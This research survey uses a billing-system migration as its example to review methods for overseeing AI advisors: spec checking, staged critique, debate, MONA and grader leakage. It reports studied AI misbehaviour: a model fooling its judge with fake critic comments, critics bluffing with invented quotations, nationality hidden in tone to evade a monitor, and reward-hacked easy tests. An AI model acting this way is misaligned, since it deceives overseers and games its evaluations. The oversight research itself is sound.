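*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much still depends on trust when a computer checks the proofs. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, all checked by Lean's kernel. They depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and state what "secure" means, and the kernel can't check whether those lines are right. People still have to read them carefully, though they are only about 1/250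 the length of the proofs. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the agents that wrote the proofs had to prove the approved version.

That separation matters because a valid proof can prove a worthless theorem. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language. One system received the deliberately false statement that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system's translation required *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

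Barstad's test of arguing both sides would expose this fault, because the same assumption also proves that 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> is *not* 51. Other faults are harder to find. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and got essentially a textbook version of Etcd's method. The model passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's actual code. In another study they cite, an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

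An advisor that earns rewards for completed proofs has a reason to choose easy theorems. A commenter on Barstad's first post observes that finding the right specification is among the hardest parts of formal verification, and is harder than the proof to delegate to an untrusted AI. But the company can test a specification by checking that it rejects versions of the program with known faults. It can also compare the outputs of the formal model and the real program on the same inputs, which Tolmach and Klaus recommend as a low-effort way to catch some errors.

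Suppose the advisor's migration plan includes a program that converts old customer records to the new format, and the advisor supplies a machine-checked proof that the program preserves every balance. The plan also depends on several things that the proof doesn't cover:

| What has to be true | How the manager could find out |
|---|---|
| Every record in the documented format keeps its balance | The proof |
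| The company's real records follow that format | Scan the records |
| Balances are all that the conversion must preserve | Ask the people who use the records |
| The new system will be ready within the year | Forecasts, judged by the advisor's record |
| The benefits are worth the risk of a bad switch | The manager's own judgement |

Clerks may have spent years typing discount codes into the fax number field, in which case customers would lose their discounts even though the theorem is true.

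The proof may also add little to the plan's overall chance of success. Suppose that, before seeing it, the manager gave the conversion program a 95% chance of being correct, the records a 90% chance of being as described, and the new system a 70% chance of being ready in time. If these are independent and the plan needs all three, it has a 60% chance of working. The proof raises the program's chance of being correct to nearly 100%, which raises the plan's chance of working to 63%.

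The advisor also chooses what to prove. It could supply a hundred valid proofs about the conversion program and never mention that the vendor is close to bankruptcy. Asking for more proofs wouldn't reveal that, but a critic with a reason to look for faults in the plan might.

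## Reviewing a plan in stages

A critic's objections are most useful if they arrive before the company has committed itself and if the advisor has to answer them. The manager could arrange this by putting the plan to switch billing systems through a fixed series of stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | The advisor sets out the steps, the assumptions and a forecast for each option, and can't change them during the review | Missing steps, and claims too vague to score |
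| Independent critique | A critic that had no part in the plan looks for faults | False assumptions, such as that the fax field contains only fax numbers |
| Rebuttal | The advisor answers the objections | The critic's own mistakes |
| Prediction of consequences | A separate predictor estimates what would follow from each option | Side effects, such as a report that the regulator would stop receiving |
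| Human decision | The manager weighs the outcomes and chooses | Risks that the company can't afford |
| Execution in steps | The company moves one batch of customers and checks the results before moving the next | Faults that nobody predicted, if they show up early |

A rebuttal can also let a fault back in, because an advisor that argues well may talk the manager out of a sound objection.

Suppose the critique, the prediction of consequences and the manager's own reading each miss 40% of a plan's faults. If they miss faults independently, 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the faults would get past all three, which is about three out of 50.

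Now suppose a quarter of all faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because nobody gave any of them the vendor's accounts. If each stage still misses 40% overall, it must miss 20% of the visible faults, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The share that survives is then

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.2^3 = 0.256.$$

About 13 of the 50 faults (25.6%) now get through, although each stage would perform as well as before if the company tested it alone. (If each stage missed 40% of the visible faults, 29.8% of all faults would survive.) A fourth stage with the same blind spot would only lower the figure from 25.6% to 25.1%, so a reviewer with different information would help more than another copy of one the company already has.

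Extra stages also make the company reject more good plans. If any of three stages can veto a plan, and each independently rejects 10% of sound plans, the company will lose about 27% of its sound plans.

### Why the proposal has to stay fixed

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called *debate*, which is the starting point for much of the research on critique and rebuttal. Two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

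"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when an agent has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not every argument about Alaska and Bali.

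A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose an agent says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. It must then say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 20 halvings they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

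They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, which illustrates the value of a fixed proposal. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In a debate, an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and on 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit.

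An advisor that may adjust its plan after every objection has the same advantage as a liar who hasn't committed to a story. By the end, the manager could have a plan that nobody has reviewed as a whole. If reviewers find a real fault, the advisor should submit a new version, and the review should restart from the first stage.

### When a critic helps

In the digit experiment, the judge lacked information that the agents had. A manager reviewing a plan often has all the documents but still can't tell whether the plan is sound. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps in that situation, using competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right.

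In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer defend its answer. In debate, another instance of the stronger model acted as critic. It first decided whether it agreed with the answer, and then both sides argued their cases, without either having to defend a view it rejected.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly. They also reviewed a selection of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself:

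| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

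The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the other two results are indistinguishable from zero. The size of the gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, while their rate of rejecting right answers hardly changed. A manager would want this improvement most, because approving a bad migration does far more harm than delaying a good one. Adding a second advocate did not help as much as adding a critic on the programming problems, where judges who heard two independent consultants still did worse than judges who heard a debate.

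A pair gained only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin of error, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a gain.

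Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the billing company could easily test for both conditions in advance. It could collect old project plans with known faults, then check whether the critic finds more of the faults than the manager does and whether the manager looks at the records when the critic objects.

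Rebuttals did not measurably help the judges. In the three successful pairs, judges who heard only the opening statements scored as well as those who heard the full debate, and the two versions led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

### What happens when models train to win

Those debates involved no training on the judge's verdicts. Advisors trained on verdicts may learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic prevents this. "Reward hacking" means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't want, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI supplies the feedback. The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge didn't have the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

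Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained at the same time, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The gain over training without a critic was small at the peak, but accuracy also stayed near that peak. This matters because a company training an advisor on billing plans would have no answer key to use in deciding when to stop.

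The critic exploited the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. It was rewarded for winning, and late in training it rarely conceded.

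In these experiments, giving the solver an extra round to rebut the critic did not help when the judge was the ordinary one. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Adding the rebuttal round raised accuracy nearly to the level debate had reached with the ordinary judge.

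A rebuttal seems to be worth the extra effort mainly when the judge can't recognise a false objection unaided. For example, a rebuttal adds little if the critic says that the migration plan ignores leap years and the manager can check the plan, but it adds more if the objection concerns database locks, which the manager has never heard of.

A program could check the answer to each of these problems. A plan may achieve its stated goal and still have a consequence nobody wants, and no program can determine whether a reviewer should have objected to the plan. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

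### Arguments too tangled to judge

A debate can also fail when both sides know that an argument is wrong. Suppose the advisor claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The advisor divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time, so the critic can't say which of the ten claims is false. A flaw in a migration plan could be hidden in the same way, spread across hundreds of reasonable-looking dependencies.

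*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with these *obfuscated arguments* by giving the critic an easier job. The advisor, or *prover*, splits its claim into parts. The critic, or *estimator*, only has to say how likely the parts are to be true, separately and together. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it gets a reward that depends on the error's size.

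Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true but rejects the whole argument because the parts can't all be true together. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these numbers is wrong. If it picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing. An honest prover whose ten parts are all true could say that 90% is too low for any part and gain 0.1 every time.

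Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover that knows the answers to all the parts can win this game with a *stable* argument, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps false arguments from benefiting the prover on average, using not too much more computation than the prover. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

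An argument is stable if small chances of error in its parts can't add up to a large chance that the conclusion is wrong. Formally, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most do, ρ is 4. For a plan with ten steps that must all succeed, ρ is 10, since a 1% chance of failure in each step can mean a 10% chance that the plan fails.

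The protocol may reject a sound plan if nobody can find a stable argument for it. The price of that caution grows quickly, because the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With three splits, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, on a scale where the largest payoff is 1. Training would have to pick out such a small reward from the noise. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* parts, or about a billion for ten parts, so the prover would have to split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

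Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, when reviewing a large software change, the estimator can point to places where bugs are likely without having to find one. It can then doubt the claims about those places until the prover supplies tests. The billing manager could apply the same rule without the mathematics by treating a plan as unproven unless its author can offer several separate reasons to expect each risky step to work.

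### Which consequences the manager should hear about

An advisor could describe thousands of consequences of the switch, but the manager has time to read about only a few. If the advisor chooses which ones to report, it can leave out the one that matters. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) studies how to reward advisors for giving a short list that omits nothing important.

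Their example is also a choice between old and new software. The manager gives each outcome a value, and the advisor knows the probabilities:

| Outcome | Value | Chance with old system | Chance with new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The expected value is 7.60 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one, so a fully informed manager would keep the old one. Suppose the advisor merges some outcomes, and the manager treats the merged ones as equally likely. If the advisor merges the two kinds of success, the values become 7.90 and 7.38, and the manager still keeps the old system. If it also merges the two kinds of failure, the values become 7.40 and 7.75, and the manager wrongly switches to the new system.

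The manager can't tell from a short list whether the missing detail matters. If the new system's 75% chance of success consisted entirely of exceeding the target, its expected value would be 7.75 and the manager ought to switch, but a list that merged the two kinds of success would look the same as before.

Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably make a single advisor provide the right list unless whoever writes the rule can fully specify how the manager decides. When no detail would change the decision, the best list is a single entry that covers every outcome, so the rule must give that entry the top score. An advisor can then always earn the top score by reporting that entry, even when it omits details that would change the decision.

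Two advisors can do better. In the *second-opinion mechanism*, one advisor (the author) writes a list, and another (the reviewer) either repeats it or splits some of its entries. If *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>R</sub> measure the simplicity of the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1, the author receives

$$2S_A - S_R,$$

minus 4 if the reviewer's list changes the manager's choice. The reviewer receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

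Suppose lists with one, two, three and four entries have simplicity scores of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the author reports a single entry, the manager sees no difference between the systems and keeps the old one by default. The reviewer then splits the entry into success and failure, the manager switches to the new system, and the author gets 2 − 2/3 − 4, or about −2.67. If the author reports success, minor failure and major failure, no further split changes the choice, so the reviewer does best by repeating the list, and the author gets 1/3. Hudson and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the reviewer repeats the author's list, and the list is as simple as it can be without leaving out detail that would change the decision.

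In the *rebuttal mechanism*, the author may split the reviewer's list once more, so a reviewer loses by raising a point that the author can answer. The equilibrium is the simplest list that leads to the fully informed choice, but that list can be uninformative. In the example, it has a single entry. If the reviewer split it into success and failure, the author would separate minor from major failures and restore the original choice. The manager would therefore correctly keep the old system without learning that the new one had a 20% chance of a major failure. A manager who has to explain the decision to the owners would do better with the second-opinion version.

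The proofs assume that both advisors hold the same beliefs and know how the manager decides. If both wrongly believe that the vendor is financially sound, neither will add its bankruptcy to the list. The basic versions also take the probabilities as given. An extended version of the second-opinion mechanism also collects honest forecasts by scoring the two advisors' forecasts against each other.

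Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on code review. A language model saw a programming problem and two solutions, and proposed tests to tell them apart. A judge that couldn't see the code had to use the tests to pick the better solution. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 for tests without further instructions, it proposed nearly 14 on average. When they insisted on brevity and relevance, it proposed just under two, but these were less useful to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The best prompts told Claude Opus 5 to act as if it were playing the second-opinion or rebuttal game. With these prompts, the judge got simpler sets of tests and picked the right solution more often than with ordinary prompts.

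No second model replied in that experiment, so it showed that a capable model can follow a description of the incentives, not that it responds to them. The researchers also trained eight open-source models with second-opinion rewards. Six learned to propose fewer tests, as intended, and accuracy stayed about the same for all but one of the eight. The smallest model proposed considerably more tests. All these programs were short, so a judge could easily understand the missing details once a test revealed them.

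### A planner and a supervisor that learn together

Another weakness of the prediction stage is that the advisor may know more about its plan than the predictor does. In 2022, Paul Christiano described a way to keep their knowledge equal by training a single model with two outputs. The *planner* proposes actions, and the *supervisor* answers people's questions about what those actions would do. People reward the planner according to how good its plan looks with the supervisor's help, and the supervisor according to how accurate its answers seem after further questions and comparison with other possible answers.

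The planner and the supervisor learn from the same data. If the planner runs a test on the billing database, the supervisor receives the result too. Christiano aims for the supervisor's answers to be at least as good as the planner's implicit beliefs, so that a plan gets a low reward if the planner predicts that people would dislike it. He doesn't expect the supervisor to predict everything correctly.

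Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, doubted that such supervision would carry over from ordinary plans to unprecedented ones. Suppose people and the supervisor can judge plans that play out within a day, and the planner learns not to propose bad ones. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm would take years to appear. The supervisor has never dealt with such a plan, and people approve it.

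Christiano replied that the story leaves out how the planner gained its new ability. Neither the planner nor the supervisor has experience with plans that last for years. If the planner learned to reason about them from shorter plans, the supervisor could have done the same, because it had the same data. Anyone who expects only the planner to improve therefore needs to explain why.

This may be because people reward the planner and the supervisor for different things. A planner that understands the distant future can use that understanding to make its plans more appealing. The supervisor improves only as far as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which is much harder for answers about the next decade than for answers about tomorrow. Christiano recognised this danger and said his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't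 use in its answers.

Alfour also worried that the planner would come to depend on outside tools and records until most of the thinking happened outside the model that the supervisor shares. Christiano answered that people also judge the planner's decisions to use such tools, including how those decisions affect safety. That helps only if the supervisor can predict those effects.

A company could test part of Alfour's objection by training both outputs on month-long projects and then asking the supervisor about completed three-year projects. Good answers would be encouraging evidence about long migrations, but weaker evidence about a plan unlike anything in the records.

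### Approval before action, or reward for results

The company also has to decide whether to reward the advisor for plans that turned out well or for plans that reviewers approved before anyone carried them out. An advisor trained on results can learn to influence how people measure them, so results may be less objective than they seem.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare the two approaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring the most reward in total, now and later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each action *a* in situation *s* only on its immediate reward:

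$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here *r<sup>I</sup>* is any immediate reward from the action, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only through steps whose purpose the overseer understands.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another when its code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its rewards were high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the reward for passing didn't affect how the model learned to write tests, so it gained nothing from making them easy, and it wrote better code than the ordinarily trained model despite earning less reward.

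In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same income and expenses more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

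The last experiment used a simple grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results for a neural-network version of the game. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

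Ideal approval came from a program that could already play properly. When Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, the best agent still never cheated, but it did what it should only 11.9% of the time. The training runs were very short, so the agent may not have had time to learn.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it, and the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The billing company's reviewers should therefore score each step before they see how it turned out. The company should use the results to decide whether to continue, but keep them out of the reward for the advice that led to them. It can still score a separate predictor on outcomes, with the precautions this requires.

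An advisor trained with MONA is unlikely to learn a brilliant plan that its reviewers can't appreciate, such as the move that baffled experts when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It can also still mislead reviewers within a single step. In the programming experiment, it could write code that recognised the expected tests and returned the right outputs without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. They judged MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

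The same advice applies when carrying out the plan, where the manager can approve each batch of customers separately. Irving and colleagues would hold a separate debate for each action, because the right next action can depend on the result of the last one.

Before it moves the first batch, the company should write down what would make it stop, such as any wrong bill that the engineers can't explain within a day. The batch also has to be big enough to reveal a problem. If a fault affects one customer in 500, a batch of 100 has only an 18% chance of including an affected customer, while a batch of 1,000 has an 86% chance.

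A trial batch can expose faults that every reviewer missed, because it doesn't depend on what the reviewers know. If it caught 60% of the faults that survived the three reviews in the earlier example, it would cut the share remaining from 25.6% to about 10%. Another reviewer with the same blind spot would barely reduce the 25.6%. Some faults take longer to appear, so the company should keep the old system working until it has closed its annual accounts.

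## When the advisor helps to grade its own advice

After the first batch of customers moves to the new billing system, someone has to decide whether the move went well. The logs will contain thousands of warnings, most of them harmless, and the quickest way to interpret them is to ask the advisor that planned the move. That person would then be judging the advisor's plan partly from the advisor's own summary.

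A report can therefore influence two things. It should influence the manager's decision, since advice that can't do so is useless. It should not influence the *evaluation label*, the verdict or outcome against which the company scores the advice. (A self-affecting forecast changes the event itself. Here the event stays the same and only the verdict on it changes.)

An advisor can influence how its advice is graded without breaking any rule. It may have chosen the measure of success. For example, if a plan defines success as sending 95% of bills on time, bills sent on time with the wrong amounts still count as successes. The advisor may also choose which warnings to mention in the summary. The grader may be another AI that learned from the advisor's answers or comes from the same developer, and so accepts the same mistakes. Or the grader may be a person who finds a fluent explanation persuasive.

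### Keeping the verdict separate from the decision

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes a procedure called *settlement factorization*. "Settlement" is the point at which advisors receive their pay or, for an AI in training, its reward. One of the examples is a company that wants to move a production system and asks several providers for plans. The procedure keeps four things apart:

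1. The advice record is a fixed version of each report that lists its claims, forecasts, assumptions and sources. People can still read the persuasive parts, but those don't count as evidence.
2. The decision record states what the company chose and what it found. It may draw on every advisor's record.
3. Each advisor has its own evaluation label, which comes from evidence outside its report, such as hidden tests, system logs, a later audit or the other advisors' reports. The chosen plan may determine which results exist, but the advisor's report can't affect how anyone turns those results into a verdict.
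4. The written explanation comes last. Whoever writes it works from the records and can't reach a different verdict.

Giving one model separate "decision" and "evaluation" prompts doesn't achieve this if the evaluation prompt contains the report or a summary of it.

Few real graders will be completely separate from the advisor, so Della Penna measures how far they fall short by comparing the actual grader with a reference procedure that the advisor can't influence, while holding the company's decision fixed. *Label leakage*, written ε, is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any verdict or group of verdicts, across all reports the advisor could submit. Suppose independent engineers would pass 70% of cases like the billing company's, but an AI grader that reads the advisor's summary passes 76%. Leakage is then at least 0.06. Leakage includes any bias the grader would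 have had without the summary, because an advisor can exploit that bias by saying what the grader is already inclined to believe.

Honest reporting remains the advisor's best choice, provided the other advisors are honest, if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

- γ is the smallest amount by which an honest report outscores a dishonest one when the reference procedure supplies the label.
- *D* is the most the advisor could gain, apart from its score, by changing the decision. A vendor's advisor gains if the vendor wins the contract, for example.
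- *L* is the most that a change of verdict can alter the advisor's pay. If pay runs from 0 to 1, *L* is 1.

The factor of 2 appears because the grader can undervalue the honest report and overvalue the dishonest one. With γ = 0.10, *D* = 0.02 and *L* = 1, the condition becomes 0.10 > 0.02 + 2ε, so the leakage ε must be below 0.04. The grader in the example has leakage of at least 0.06, so it does not meet the condition.

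A margin of 0.10 is also harder to get than it looks, because the Brier score penalises small lies so lightly that a penalty of 0.10 takes a lie of about 32 percentage points (the square root of 0.10). Even with leakage just under 0.04, the condition would give no guarantee against an advisor saying 90% when it believed 70%.

### What higher pay and random audits buy

Multiplying the advisor's pay by *c* changes the condition to

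$$c\,(\gamma - 2L\varepsilon) > D.$$

Higher pay makes honesty more valuable to the advisor, so enough pay can outweigh any fixed outside interest in the decision. But it also raises the reward for influencing the grader. If 2*L*ε is at least γ, no amount of pay will satisfy the condition, and in Della Penna's worst case a raise only makes cheating more profitable. Raising pay also can't help if the outside interest grows with it, as it might for a vendor whose contract grows with the company's budget.

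Random audits work differently. With probability *p*, the company uses the reference procedure instead of the usual grader, which cuts leakage from ε to (1 − *p*)ε. With the same γ, *D* and *L* as before, the company would need the following:

| Leakage | Pay needed | Or audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | No increase | None |
| 0.045 | More than double | More than 11% |
| 0.06 | No amount is enough | More than 33% |
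| 0.10 | No amount is enough | More than 60% |

If an independent audit costs $5,000 and the AI grader costs $50, auditing a third of cases brings the average cost per case to about $1,700. Smaller reductions in leakage may not help, since going from 0.10 to 0.06 still leaves the condition unmet. The audits must also be unpredictable, because an advisor that could tell which cases the company would audit could be honest in those and mislead the grader in the rest.

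To estimate leakage, the company can grade the same cases repeatedly and change only the advisor's report, for example by removing it or rewriting it to be more persuasive. Detecting a four-point change in a pass rate of about 70% takes roughly 2,000 gradings of each version, which is practical for an AI grader. If the company has no reference procedure, it can use its usual grader on a stand-in report as the reference. Della Penna proves that leakage measured this way is at most twice the leakage measured against the best possible reference. But the comparison won't reveal a bias that the grader has regardless of what it reads.

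Such tests can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but not that it is small, because the advisor might think of a report that nobody tried. A guarantee that it is small has to come from the grader's design. One option is *differential privacy*, which adds enough randomness to ensure that no change to the report can alter the probability of any verdict by more than a fixed factor. But if an advisor could otherwise control the grader completely, keeping leakage down to 0.04 would mean following the grader in only 4% of cases and tossing a coin in the rest. The label would then carry almost no information about the advice, so it is better to keep the report away from the grader.

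### Whether models favour their own work

The advisor itself is the most obvious grader to avoid. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with summaries by people and by the other models, without seeing who wrote them. All three favoured their own. When asked which summary was its own, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and the better the models were at this, the more they favoured their own work.

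News summaries have no right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own is biased or writes better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. In cases where exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The second figure matters more to an overseer, who wants a grader to catch the advisor's mistakes. Judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

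A model may choose its own wrong answer because it favours its own answers or because it fails to detect the error. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). Judges often chose that one too. On one set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points less likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's. Across nine datasets and 16 models, uncertainty about which answers were wrong accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. For example, Gemma 2 9B was still 22.9 points more likely to choose its own inferior answers on a test of general helpfulness.

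Telling a judge who wrote something can create a bias where none existed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of a writing style. The judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know the source. With labels added, they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety that uses leading models as judges, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family.

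The billing company should therefore hide the advisor's identity from the grader, which takes almost no effort. This won't help when the grader mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one regardless of who wrote it, and most of the measured effect seems to come from such mistakes.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

When the outcome won't be known for years, the company might score advisors against one another. Suppose 51 advisors are each right 70% of the time about some fact, and the company rewards each one if the majority's conclusion proves correct. One advisor's false report changes the majority only if the other 50 are evenly split, which happens about once in 700 cases, so an advisor gains almost nothing by being honest. Della Penna proposes comparing each advisor with the majority of the *other* 50 instead. That majority is nearly always right, so an honest report matches it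 about 70% of the time and a false one about 30%.

This assumes that the advisors make their mistakes independently. If most of them share a mistake, the scheme pays each one to repeat it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

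$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two graders with error rates of 10% and 5% made independent errors, only 0.5% of false claims would get past both, and the weaker grader would expose 90% of the better one's mistakes by disagreeing. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% of false claims would get past both, and the weaker grader would expose only 51% of the better one's mistakes.

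A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. The two models in a pair both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

Using models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each grader's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family. Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much independent information as two.

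More capable models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities rose, even after allowing for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes were also more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or underlying design.

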